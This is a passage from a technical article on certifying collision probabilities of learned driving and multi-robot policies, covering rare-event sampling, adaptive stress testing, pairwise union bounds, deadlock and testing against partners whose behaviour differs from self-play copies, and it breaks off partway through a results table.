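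p = P(J ≤ b₁) × P(J ≤ b₂ | J ≤ b₁) × … × P(J ≤ 0 | J ≤ bₘ)

The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw n starting states from the starting distribution, simulate them and sort them by J.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest J and set the threshold just above them, so that the first factor is 0.1.
3. From each state kept, generate a chain of new ones by making small random changes. Reject any change that takes J above the threshold, and accept the others with a probability that depends on how likely the new state is under the starting distribution. The chains then sample that distribution restricted to runs below the threshold.
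4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new states until at least a tenth of them collide.
5. Multiply the share of collisions in the last batch by 0.1 for every threshold.

Each level lowers the reachable probability by a factor of ten, so the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If p is 10⁻⁴ and the samples at each level are independent, the squared relative errors of the four factors add up to about 36/n with n runs per level. A 10% error then takes 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in all, instead of a million. The real number is higher because states within a chain are correlated.

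*Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to two aircraft that pass each other in opposite directions, 1,000 metres apart sideways. A conflict means they come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other. The observing aircraft knows the other's position, speed and acceleration only approximately, so the researchers drew these values at random and used the smallest distance in each run to set the thresholds. With 100 samples per level, the first conflicts appeared at the third level after the initial batch, and by the fourth there were enough to estimate the conflict probability at 0.52 × 10⁻⁴. The whole calculation took 500 samples. At that probability, 500 plain random samples would contain no conflict about 97% of the time.

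With so few samples, the relative error is at least 60%. Their acceptance rule also contains an extra factor that favours states close to the target, so the chains don't sample the distribution the method requires. The effect is visible in their introductory example, which estimates the probability that a random point lands in a small circle. The exact answer is about 0.00025, but subset simulation gave 0.02, compared with 0.00015 from 100,000 plain samples. The estimate for the aircraft is probably too high as well.

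Mishra and colleagues change the starting conditions because a related method, which copies promising trajectories partway through a run, works only if random events then make the copies diverge. In a deterministic model such as the three steering cars, every copy would follow the same path.

### An estimate that misses one kind of collision

Suppose a single random number X, drawn from a standard normal distribution, decides the outcome of a run, and a collision occurs if X is at least 4 or at most −3. A tester who knows only about the upper region draws from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, and weights the results to correct for the change. The estimate settles near 0.00003, the probability that X is at least 4. The true collision probability is 0.00138, about 44 times higher. The lower region starts seven standard deviations below the centre of the tester's distribution, so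 only about one draw in 800 billion lands there.

This is an instance of a theorem in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020). They prove that with any realistic number of samples, such an estimate is very likely to be close to the wrong value, and the spread of the results does not reveal the error. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because its expected value includes samples that the tester will never see.

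Arief and colleagues also showed the effect in experiments on a two-dimensional problem with two separate regions of failure. The *cross-entropy method* simulates a batch, fits a simple distribution to the worst cases, draws the next batch from it, and repeats. With a single bell curve, it found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although their apparent error was below 5% in most cases. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method gave good estimates with two bell curves, but a tester with a black-box policy doesn't know how many are needed.

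Subset simulation has this weakness because it searches for collisions by following near misses. If one kind of collision develops gradually and another comes from states whose neighbours all look safe, the first threshold can discard all the samples near the second kind.

Arief and colleagues deliberately overestimate the set of failures. They train a classifier on simulated cases, enlarge the region it labels as failures until it must contain all of them, and estimate the probability of that larger region. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, assuming that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. The assumption is plausible for their main test, in which a car follows another whose driver accelerates and brakes at random. Plain sampling produced no crash in 10,000 runs of this test, and they report that their method could check a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ in about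 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The assumption fails for the three steering cars, because moving a car further in the same direction can take it past the others and out of danger.

Another option is to find every failure region first. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* does this for the enlarged region by locating the most likely point in each part of it. According to *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), finding all such points can take too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. The bound of Dietrich and colleagues does not require a complete list of failure regions or an assumption about their shape. It remains valid when the surrogate misses a region because the last term of the formula allows for failures not seen in any run. This term is also why the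 bound is so loose for rare collisions.

### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures with reinforcement learning. The learning agent controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other traffic, and tries to make the system under test fail. In the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the agent's reward has three parts:

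- At every step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the smallest distance between the vehicles.

The distance penalty guides the agent towards a collision. Adding the log-probabilities of the disturbances is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so among the runs that collide, the one with the most likely disturbances earns the highest reward. Without the log-probability term, the agent would return implausible cases, such as an oncoming driver who swerves into the car at the last moment.

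Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft systems that includes ACAS Xu. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following the system's advice. A near mid-air collision meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated flights for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

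Some of the three-aircraft failures happened because the systems agree in pairs which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Each aircraft can therefore receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then fly at the same vertical rate while they approach each other horizontally. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a failure, which, as with any falsifier, is not a collision rate. Lee and colleagues say that when the search finds no failure, as in the other 82 encounters, it remains uncertain whether none exists or the algorithm missed it.

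Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one, so its probability is an upper bound. This bound applies to each sequence of disturbances separately. It doesn't limit the overall collision rate, because many less likely sequences can together have a much higher probability. The bound also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a less likely one.

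### Learning to generate many failures

Finding the most likely failure doesn't show a tester all the other ways a policy can fail. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into sequences of disturbances. In each round, the method simulates the sequences the model generates, ranks them by how close they came to a failure, and retrains the model on the least safe ones. Over successive rounds, the model should learn to produce failures in roughly the proportions in which they would occur.

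Wang and colleagues needed their 5,020 collisions to check whether it does. They first trained one model for all four directions the other vehicle could come from. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked the rest. They then trained a separate model for each direction. Between 0.5% and 21% of the generated sequences caused a collision, depending on the direction. They also measured *coverage*, how much of the variety among the real failures the generated ones reproduce. Coverage was 0.90 for vehicles from the north but only 0.43 for those from the west.

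A method that produces more collisions may cover fewer kinds of them. When Wang and colleagues compressed the northern model into a faster one, the share of sequences that caused a collision rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar distortion with the cross-entropy method. In the scenario with traffic from the north, the method drew too few failures from two groups and too many from a third, rare group. These gaps were visible only by comparison with the three weeks of plain simulation.

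### A commercial self-driving truck

Most of these methods had been shown to work only on simple driving rules. Warner and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and random errors distort the car's perceived position. The errors grow with distance, and for a car 50 metres ahead, their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

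| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Share of test runs with a collision | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 14 hours |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3% | 17 hours |

The scenario was difficult enough that the Intelligent Driver Model failed in 40.1% of runs under plain sampling. The commercial planner never failed in its 2,000 plain runs, but both searches found collisions in less time than those runs took.

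Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions, but nearly all of them followed a similar pattern. They also required much less likely errors. The average log-probability of its collisions was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model. Because the scale is logarithmic, this gap means that the errors behind a typical collision from the reinforcement-learning agent would practically never occur under the assumed noise. The agent was meant to find the most likely failure but did not, partly because it needlessly shifted the car's perceived position to the right before the leftward shift that caused the collision.

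The diffusion model produced only nine collisions, but the errors in them were about as likely as those in plain sampling. In four of them, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. These five may be more useful to an engineer than the other method's hundreds of near-identical collisions, because each is a plausible situation in which better planning could have helped.

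Despite the title of their paper, Warner and colleagues don't weight the failures or estimate a collision probability. The 94.6% and the 3% describe the searches, so the only evidence about the collision rate comes from the 2,000 plain runs, which put it at no more than 0.15% with 95% confidence. The nine collisions show only that the rate is above zero. Even a precise estimate would apply only to the assumed errors, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor instead of measuring a real one.

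Research on testing self-driving cars concentrates on finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker. The practitioners chose to ask how to test driving systems that a single network controls end to end, and how to argue that the testing is complete. Of the 17 relevant papers the researchers selected, 16 generate critical scenarios and only one deals with completeness.

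A search can still contribute to a certificate if the tester uses it to build the proposal distribution. The tester would collect failures with several search methods, fit a distribution to them, mix it with the original distribution and draw fresh runs from the mixture. The fitted distribution needs a density that can be computed, because the importance weights depend on it, so a generator that only produces samples isn't enough. If the searches missed a kind of collision, runs drawn from the original distribution could still find it.

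## Can a group of vehicles be checked two at a time?

A group of n vehicles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and every collision involves at least one pair. A tester could therefore try to replace one check of ten vehicles with 45 much smaller ones. With methods that work through the whole state space, the smaller checks may be the only ones possible. A grid for the three steering cars would have about 10¹⁸ cells. A grid for two of them would have only about a million, because three variables are enough to describe the position and heading of one car relative to the other. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) computed the safe set for two air taxis, which can also change speed, within an hour on one graphics card (*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*).

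### Adding up the pairs

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that vehicles i and j collide during a run of the whole group. By the union bound,

P(any collision) ≤ Σ pᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

If each of the 45 pairs among ten vehicles collides in at most 0.01% of runs, the group has a collision in at most 0.45% of runs. Adding the pairs' collision probabilities overestimates the group's probability only because runs in which several pairs collide are counted more than once.

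Each pᵢⱼ has to describe the pair with the other eight vehicles present and reacting. Simulating two vehicles on an empty plane measures a different probability, and the union bound does not relate it to pᵢⱼ.

### A third car

Suppose the steering cars follow a simple policy. A car drives straight on unless another car is coming straight at it from a metre away or less, in which case it turns left at full lock and keeps turning. Cars A and B drive side by side, with B 0.4 metres to the left of A. Car C approaches A head-on from one metre ahead. Each pair is safe on its own:

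- A and B drive straight on and stay 0.4 metres apart.
- A and C both turn left and pass each other at 0.39 metres.
- B and C drive straight on, because C is not heading for B, and pass at 0.4 metres.

When all three are present, A turns left to avoid C and drives towards B, which continues straight because nothing is coming at it. After about 0.7 seconds, A and B are within the collision distance of 0.25 metres. From this start, the collision probability is zero for each pair on its own, but A and B collide every time when all three are present.

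The cars could avoid the collision if B turned left at the same moment as A. The two would then stay 0.4 metres apart and both would miss C. But B would have to swerve when no car is on course to hit it, which a test with two cars never requires.

A group of vehicles can be in a joint state where every pair could avoid a collision on its own, but no joint action saves all the pairs at once. This is called a *leaky corner*. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that started with every pair inside its safe set. Each aircraft used a safety filter, a program that changes the policy's action when a pair is about to leave its safe set. The filter worked with two aircraft, but with three, some came closer than the required distance. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a leaky corner. They did not compute the safe set for three aircraft, so a joint manoeuvre that kept all three far enough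 apart may have existed.

Pairwise safety carries over to the group under extra conditions. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) proves that three vehicles stay safe when a joint controller assigns each vehicle another one to avoid. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can be responsible for one pair. Four vehicles form six pairs, which are too many to divide this way if all six are in danger at once.

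*Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) builds each pair's safety condition around an evasive manoeuvre chosen in advance. If a vehicle uses the same manoeuvre for every neighbour, avoiding one can't conflict with avoiding another. The roundabout policy's reserved discs work similarly, since a vehicle can always circle inside its own disc.

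*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) proves a union bound for vehicles with random disturbances. Each pair has a condition that limits how fast its time to collision may shrink, and the bound holds if one joint control meets every pair's condition at every moment. The paper also allows emergency manoeuvres, but only by assuming "non-interference", meaning that a manoeuvre to escape one vehicle never breaks the conditions for the others. This assumption rules out manoeuvres like Car A's left turn.

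Aviation has some data on how much a third vehicle matters in practice. In *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009) studied the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. They found 3,803 encounters among more than two aircraft in US radar recordings, over 95% of which involved exactly three. They then simulated many similar three-aircraft encounters, with the real TCAS software on one of the aircraft.

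The study measured the *risk ratio*, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 13.33% with two intruders present, but would have been 2.72% if TCAS could have dealt with each one separately. Checking one intruder at a time would therefore have understated the remaining risk by a factor of about five. The third aircraft increased the vertical distance between the first two in 42% of encounters and reduced it in 29%, so it was not always harmful.

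### Chain reactions and deadlock

Only one aircraft in those simulations carried TCAS, so its manoeuvres could not trigger TCAS on another aircraft. When every vehicle in a group runs an avoidance policy, one vehicle's manoeuvre can trigger another's. Suppose the policy in the three-car example also made a car turn away from a neighbour that gets too close. B would then turn left to avoid A, possibly into the path of a fourth car on its other side. Each car in such a row reacts later than the one before it and has less room, and a two-car test includes only the first reaction.

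Choi and colleagues tested an earlier learned policy, trained with four simulated drones, in groups of four and eight. The share of recorded moments with two drones closer than the safety distance rose from 0.04% with four drones to 9.1% with eight. The number of pairs rose less than fivefold, from 6 to 28, so the extra pairs alone can't explain the increase. But the layout also changed, from random positions to two parallel lines, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of layout from that of group size. Their own method, which trains the policy to avoid having several neighbours nearby, had no recorded moments with drones that close in either test.

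Deadlock is harder to divide into pairs. If four robots arrive at a crossing together and each is programmed to give way to the robot on its right, all four wait forever. Any two of them alone would get through, because at most one would have to wait, so even correct results for all six pairs would not reveal the deadlock. The union bound works for collisions because a collision is an event between two vehicles, but a deadlock can require more than two.

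Symmetry is a common cause of deadlock. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025), agents that don't share their intentions get stuck because each has to decide alone which side to pass the others on. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) checks for this symmetry between two robots. If their relative motion is almost along the line between them, the method flags a possible deadlock and slightly changes a robot's speed.

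A larger deadlock may need a joint plan. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) lets a learned policy steer until it detects a deadlock, then has a planner compute a short joint route for the robots involved. It counts a run as successful only if every robot reaches its goal without a collision, so a tester can measure success only by running the whole team.

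### Replacing the networks with decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to get a valid sum over pairs without simulating the whole group each time. Their drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, exchange messages and look for three targets. A collision means that two drones occupy the same cell. The method has four stages:

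1. Turn each drone's observations and messages into 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. Train a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to choose the same actions as the neural network. This is called *distillation*.
3. Translate the trees into a finite model for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities over all possible paths instead of sampling some of them.
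4. Compute the collision probability of each pair and add up the results.

The fourth stage has to account for the other drones, since a drone's action depends on all its neighbours. Farooq and Iqbal ran 1,000 separate calibration rollouts and recorded how drones moved in different contexts. A context combines one of 16 grid regions, one of four levels for the number of neighbours and one of three distance ranges, which makes 48 contexts. In the model for a pair, every other drone moves at random with the frequencies recorded for its context.

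| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10% (PRISM, joint model) |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% (simulation) |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38% (simulation) |
| 10 | 45 | about 1.35% (projected) | not tested |

*Collision probabilities reported by Farooq and Iqbal.*

The sums are close to the whole-group results, so third drones seem to have caused few problems that the neighbour model missed. However, the grid was fairly empty, with seven drones on 400 cells. The figure for ten drones is a projection that assumes 0.03% for each of the 45 pairs. It is above Farooq and Iqbal's limit of 1%, although they describe it as approaching that limit.

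Several steps lack a proof. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision probability exceeds the trees' by at most the disagreement rate times the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, this bound is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the total below 1%, the trees would have to disagree with the networks in fewer than about one case in 28,000. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three neighbours in range, which is when an accurate model matters most for checking pairs.

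The neighbour model is also an estimate. Half of the contexts that occurred had 87 samples or fewer. If drones make a certain move 1% of the time in some context, there is a 42% chance that it never appears in 87 samples. The method gives unseen moves in sparse contexts a small probability, but this is a guess, and the pairwise collision probabilities that depend on it are as low as 0.008%.

Farooq and Iqbal also calculate how much calibration errors could add up to. Halving the number of calibration rollouts changed the estimated collision probability by 0.08 percentage points. They allow an error of this size for each of the 21 pairs among seven drones, which totals 1.68 points. They state that the result would still be well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives about 2.1%.

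Much of the evidence that the real networks are safe therefore comes from simulating the whole group. Farooq and Iqbal ran 10,000 five-drone episodes with the original networks and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. If these were independent runs of one set of networks, 20 collisions would give an upper bound of 0.33% at 99% confidence. This bound is almost the same as the trees' 0.3%, and it requires neither distillation nor a neighbour model. The trees still let an engineer trace which questions lead to a collision.

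### A proof that leaves the other vehicles free

ReBAR, the proof method of Dong and colleagues, also works pair by pair, using the position of one agent relative to the other. In absolute coordinates, two moving agents could collide almost anywhere, so the dangerous states would cover the whole map. In relative coordinates, they form a region around zero. The method encloses this region in a polygon:

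1. Choose a direction in the plane of relative positions.
2. Consider all joint states from which the networks would steer the pair into a collision at the next step, and find the one whose relative position lies furthest in that direction.
3. Draw a line through that position, at right angles to the direction. Every dangerous relative position lies on or behind the line.
4. Repeat for other directions until the lines enclose the region.

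Step 2 is a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with linear equations in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The network's units must be piecewise linear. If it is uncertain which linear piece of a unit applies, a 0-or-1 variable represents the choice.

Dong and colleagues prove by induction that if each pair's polygon lies inside that pair's collision set, a group that starts without a collision never has one. A step that begins without a collision begins outside every polygon, so it also ends without a collision.

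The lemma still holds when one member of a pair reacts to a third agent, as in the three-car example, because each network takes the joint state of the whole group as input and the search in step 2 covers all of it. A relative position counts as dangerous if any arrangement of the other agents would make the pair collide. For a policy like that of cars A and B, the polygon would include positions where A swerves into B because of a third car, so the pair would correctly fail the test.

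This also makes the method conservative, because the search includes arrangements of the other agents that may never occur. If a tester left the other agents out or fixed their positions to save time, the lemma would no longer cover reactions to them.

In trials with two to ten agents, the computation took between 202 and 322 seconds per pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take about four hours to check one after another, or a little over five minutes with enough computers to check them all at once. The networks in these trials followed fixed patterns of motion, and Dong and colleagues had not trained them to avoid each other. The trials therefore show how the run time grows and that the method finds unsafe regions, but the method didn't prove a group of ten safe in any of them.

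The polygons are still useful when the proof fails. During operation, a much simpler calculation uses them to check whether the current positions, given their measurement errors, could lead to a collision at the next step. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds per pair.

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) ran a different pairwise check on eight real drones outdoors. Each drone computes a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds on its current course, broadcasts it, and takes avoiding action if it overlaps another drone's box. Each box depends only on its own drone's motion, so a third drone doesn't affect the comparison between two others until a drone swerves. The old box then no longer describes that drone's path, and the others need a new broadcast. A full check took about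 half a second, most of it for communication. No drones collided in six swarm flights.

### Barrier functions with random rollouts

A *control barrier function* is a measure of safety, h, that is positive in safe states. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly the controller may let it fall, so h never becomes negative. In a group, each pair of vehicles has its own h, and the controller has to choose one joint action that meets this condition for every pair.

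*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) combines such a controller with random rollouts. It adds a term to each pair's h, weighted by ψ, that increases when two nearby agents steer apart. Its first theorem guarantees that without noise, this sum stays at or above zero forever for every pair, provided that at every moment some joint action meets all the conditions. The theorem assumes that such an action exists instead of proving it, so there could still be states where none does. The guarantee also covers only the sum, which can be positive when two agents are already too close but are steering apart.

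They then simulate the group with random noise and apply the empirical Bernstein bound, the formula that Dietrich and colleagues use for weighted runs. It bounds the probability that a rollout's safety margin falls below a tenth of the largest margin seen. A rollout below that threshold counts as a violation even if no vehicles collide. The formula assumes that the results are independent, but they aren't, because the largest margin comes from the same batch of rollouts.

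Margapuri and colleagues tested only two and three agents, in 100 groups of 50 rollouts for each noise level. With two agents, the average violation rate rose from 2.8% at the lowest noise level to 9.1% at the highest. With three, it rose from 6.5% to 10.2%. They tabulate bounds of 15% to 16%, but these omit the observed violation rate, which their theorem adds to the bound. Fifty rollouts are also too few for the theorem's formula. Even with no violations, it gives a bound of 14% at 90% confidence, compared with 4.5% from the zero-failure rule.

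Margapuri and colleagues stopped at three agents to keep the computation manageable, because their controller solves an optimization problem at every time step.

### Simulating the whole group

Direct sampling of the whole group needs no assumption about third vehicles, because every run includes them. To show with 99% confidence that ten vehicles collide in at most 0.1% of runs, a tester needs 4,603 collision-free runs. The number would be the same for two vehicles or fifty.

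Testing pairs takes more runs than testing all ten vehicles together. The group's 0.1% limit is divided among the 45 pairs, so each pair may have a collision probability of at most about 0.002%. If the vehicles are interchangeable, testing one pair is enough, but it takes about 207,000 collision-free runs. These runs simulate 414,000 vehicles in total, compared with 46,000 in the 4,603 runs of ten.

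A run with ten vehicles might take more than five times as much computing time as a run with two, because each vehicle has more neighbours to process. If computing time is proportional to the number of pairs, one run of ten takes about as long as 45 runs of two, one for each pair. Simulating the pairs separately therefore saves time only if the time per run grows faster than the number of pairs, and it leaves out any effect a third vehicle has on a pair. Working in pairs helps most with grids, model checking and other exact methods.

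Adding up bounds for pairs also weakens the result of a test that already includes the whole group. For the 4,603 clean runs, computing a separate bound for each of the 45 pairs and adding them up gives a bound of 8.2%, compared with 0.1% when the group is treated as a whole.

Two-vehicle runs can still help explain a collision found in a group. In a deterministic simulator, the tester can repeat the run from the same starting state with only the two vehicles that collided. If they collide again, the fault lies in how the policy handles that pair. If they pass safely, another vehicle contributed to the collision, and the tester can add the others back one at a time to find which.

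## What if other agents behave differently from those in the test?

Simulating the whole group shows how third vehicles affect a pair, but only for the driving behavior simulated. In most of the group tests described so far, every vehicle ran the same policy. On a real road or in a shared warehouse, the other vehicles may run another company's software, run an older version of the network, or have human drivers.

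A rollout therefore tests a combination of policies. Call the policy under test π and the policy of its partners σ. The N rollouts of a test bound the collision probability p(π, σ) for the σ in the simulator, and for no other. If a share m(σ) of real encounters involves partners of kind σ, the overall collision probability is

p(π) = Σ m(σ) p(π, σ), summed over all kinds of partner

A tester can draw the kind of partner at random along with the starting positions, and all the earlier formulas still apply. But the certificate then also depends on how often each kind is drawn. If 1% of real encounters involve a kind of partner that never appeared in the test, those encounters alone can raise the collision probability by up to one percentage point.

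### Two cars that both turn left

In the earlier example with three steering cars, a car turns left at full lock when another car within a metre is heading straight at it. Two cars with this policy that meet head-on each swerve to their own left and pass 0.39 metres apart, which is more than the collision distance of 0.25 metres.

Turning right would work just as well. Suppose a second developer trains cars that do, and one of them meets a left-turning car. Because the cars face each other, one car's left is the other's right, so both swerve towards the same side. When each has turned through an angle φ, the distance between them is

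1 − 2r sin φ, with r = 0.545 metres

and they collide after 0.69 seconds.

Now suppose each developer simulates 27,000 head-on meetings between copies of its own policy, all starting far enough apart to avoid a collision. Neither sees a collision, so each can certify with 99% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.017%. Both certificates are correct, but every head-on meeting between the two fleets ends in a crash.

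The left-turning car also hits a car that drives straight on, because the closest distance between them is 0.22 metres. When both cars ran copies of the same policy, the other car's swerve provided part of the clearance.

| The other car | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Turns left as well | 0.78 m |
| Drives straight on | 1.06 m |
| Turns right | 1.34 m |

*Approximate distance at which a left-turning car must start its turn to avoid a head-on collision.*

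A policy that turned at 1.4 metres would be safe with all three. A test among copies cannot show that this policy is better than one that turns at one metre, because neither collides in that test.

### Four kinds of partner

| Partner | Behaviour | Errors the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectory | Repeats what a real road user did, whatever the tested car does | Standoffs, chain reactions, drivers who take advantage of a cautious car |
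| Rule-based driver | Follows its lane and keeps a gap to the car ahead | Mistakes with drivers who push in or negotiate |
| Copy of the tested policy | Makes the same choices as the tested car | Dependence on a shared convention |
| Adversary | Tries to cause a collision | Standoffs with drivers who also give way |

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much the choice of other agents matters. They trained a driving policy by *self-play*, with copies of one network controlling all the vehicles. They then tested it in 1,000 busy traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads and another 1,000 scenes picked at random. The policy controlled one car, and they varied what controlled the others.

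| Partners | Busy scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based (Intelligent Driver Model) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Network trained to imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Recorded trajectories | 21.2% | 9.5% |

*Share of scenes in which the self-play policy caused a collision, from Distelzweig and colleagues.*

They give no uncertainty for these rates, but it can be calculated from the number of scenes. In the busy scenes, the exact 95% intervals are 0.2% to 1.2% with copies and 2.9% to 5.4% with rule-based drivers, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 4.0% and 4.6% could be due to chance.

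More training didn't steadily reduce collisions with rule-based drivers. Over 100 billion training steps, the rate of these collisions remained about ten times higher than the rate with copies, which stayed close to zero.

The 21.2% is harder to interpret because a recorded car cannot brake to avoid the tested car. It may hit the tested car from behind or pull in too close in front of it. The researchers therefore count only collisions that the tested car caused, but their rule usually blames a car that runs into the one ahead. If a recorded car cuts in sharply and the tested car hits it, the collision can still count against the policy.

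Rule-based drivers make the opposite error likely because they are so predictable. On a widely used benchmark with rule-based traffic, a planner that does little more than follow its lane and check for collisions scores 92 out of 100. In the busy scenes, which also use rule-based traffic, the same planner reached its goal only 25% of the time.

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained partners whose style they could set to aggressive, normal or cautious. All five planners they tested caused more collisions among cautious partners than among aggressive ones. Cautious cars stop where other drivers would go, and one reversed at an intersection to make room for an aggressive car. Testing with only aggressive partners would miss this problem.

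### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known result of this kind in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, Gigaflow, a single network controlled up to 150 road users at once and drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training. Each agent had its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic.

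After training, the agents drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But for this test they reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the agents act more often, and set every agent to prioritise safety. The agents therefore met only careful copies of themselves, and none of the careless drivers that people share the road with.

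They also tested the policy among rule-based drivers in 44,097 short scenes from the Waymo data, and it had 187 collisions. After examining each one, they attributed 55.6% to behaviour by the rule-based cars that the policy could not avoid, such as swerving straight into it, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged only five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so those five amount to at least one collision per 880 kilometres or so, more than 3,000 times the policy's rate among copies of itself. The scenes also had unfamiliar maps and noisy sensor data, which may explain part of the difference.

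Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on a real car. Their two networks trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow.

One of their tests resembles the left-turn example. They set up 63 scenes in which two copies approached an intersection or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a line where it should give way. The cars would have collided at constant speed, but none did. In 59% of the scenes, however, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the network changed who yielded in only one scene. The copies' convention for who goes first worked between them, but it differed from the traffic code. A human on the main road would usually expect the other car to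 wait, and if neither yields, they may collide.

In CARLA, a driving simulator with its own rule-based traffic, the policies sometimes led to standoffs. A car would pull out to pass another vehicle and meet an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither cleared the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

In their training records, a careful car could do little to avoid colliding with a careless one. Each simulated car had a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. Careless cars, those with a weight below 0.1, were involved in 49% of the collisions, although only 19% of random pairs include one. Their figures imply that a pair with one careless car collided about 3.6 times as often as a pair with none, and a pair with two about 13 times as often. When only one car was careless, the other car's exact weight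 made little difference.

It is unclear how much varied partners in training help. Gigaflow used them and did well among rule-based drivers, but the Tartu policies also trained with varied partners. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network with varied reward weights and another without. Among rule-based drivers in the busy scenes, the network with varied weights caused a collision 3.7% of the time and the other 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both had about a tenth as much training as Gigaflow, so variety may help only with much more training.

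### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Training a policy only among copies of itself, called self-play, does not push it toward human conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first train a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. They then train the driving policy by self-play, with a penalty that grows as its choices diverge from the imitating network's. Thirty minutes of recordings were enough to have an effect.

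The same policies were each tested driving one car in 200 scenes, chosen because the recorded paths cross many times. The other cars either followed the Intelligent Driver Model or repeated their recorded human trajectories. Each scene ran ten times.

| Human data used in training | Rule-based partners | Recorded humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.5 |
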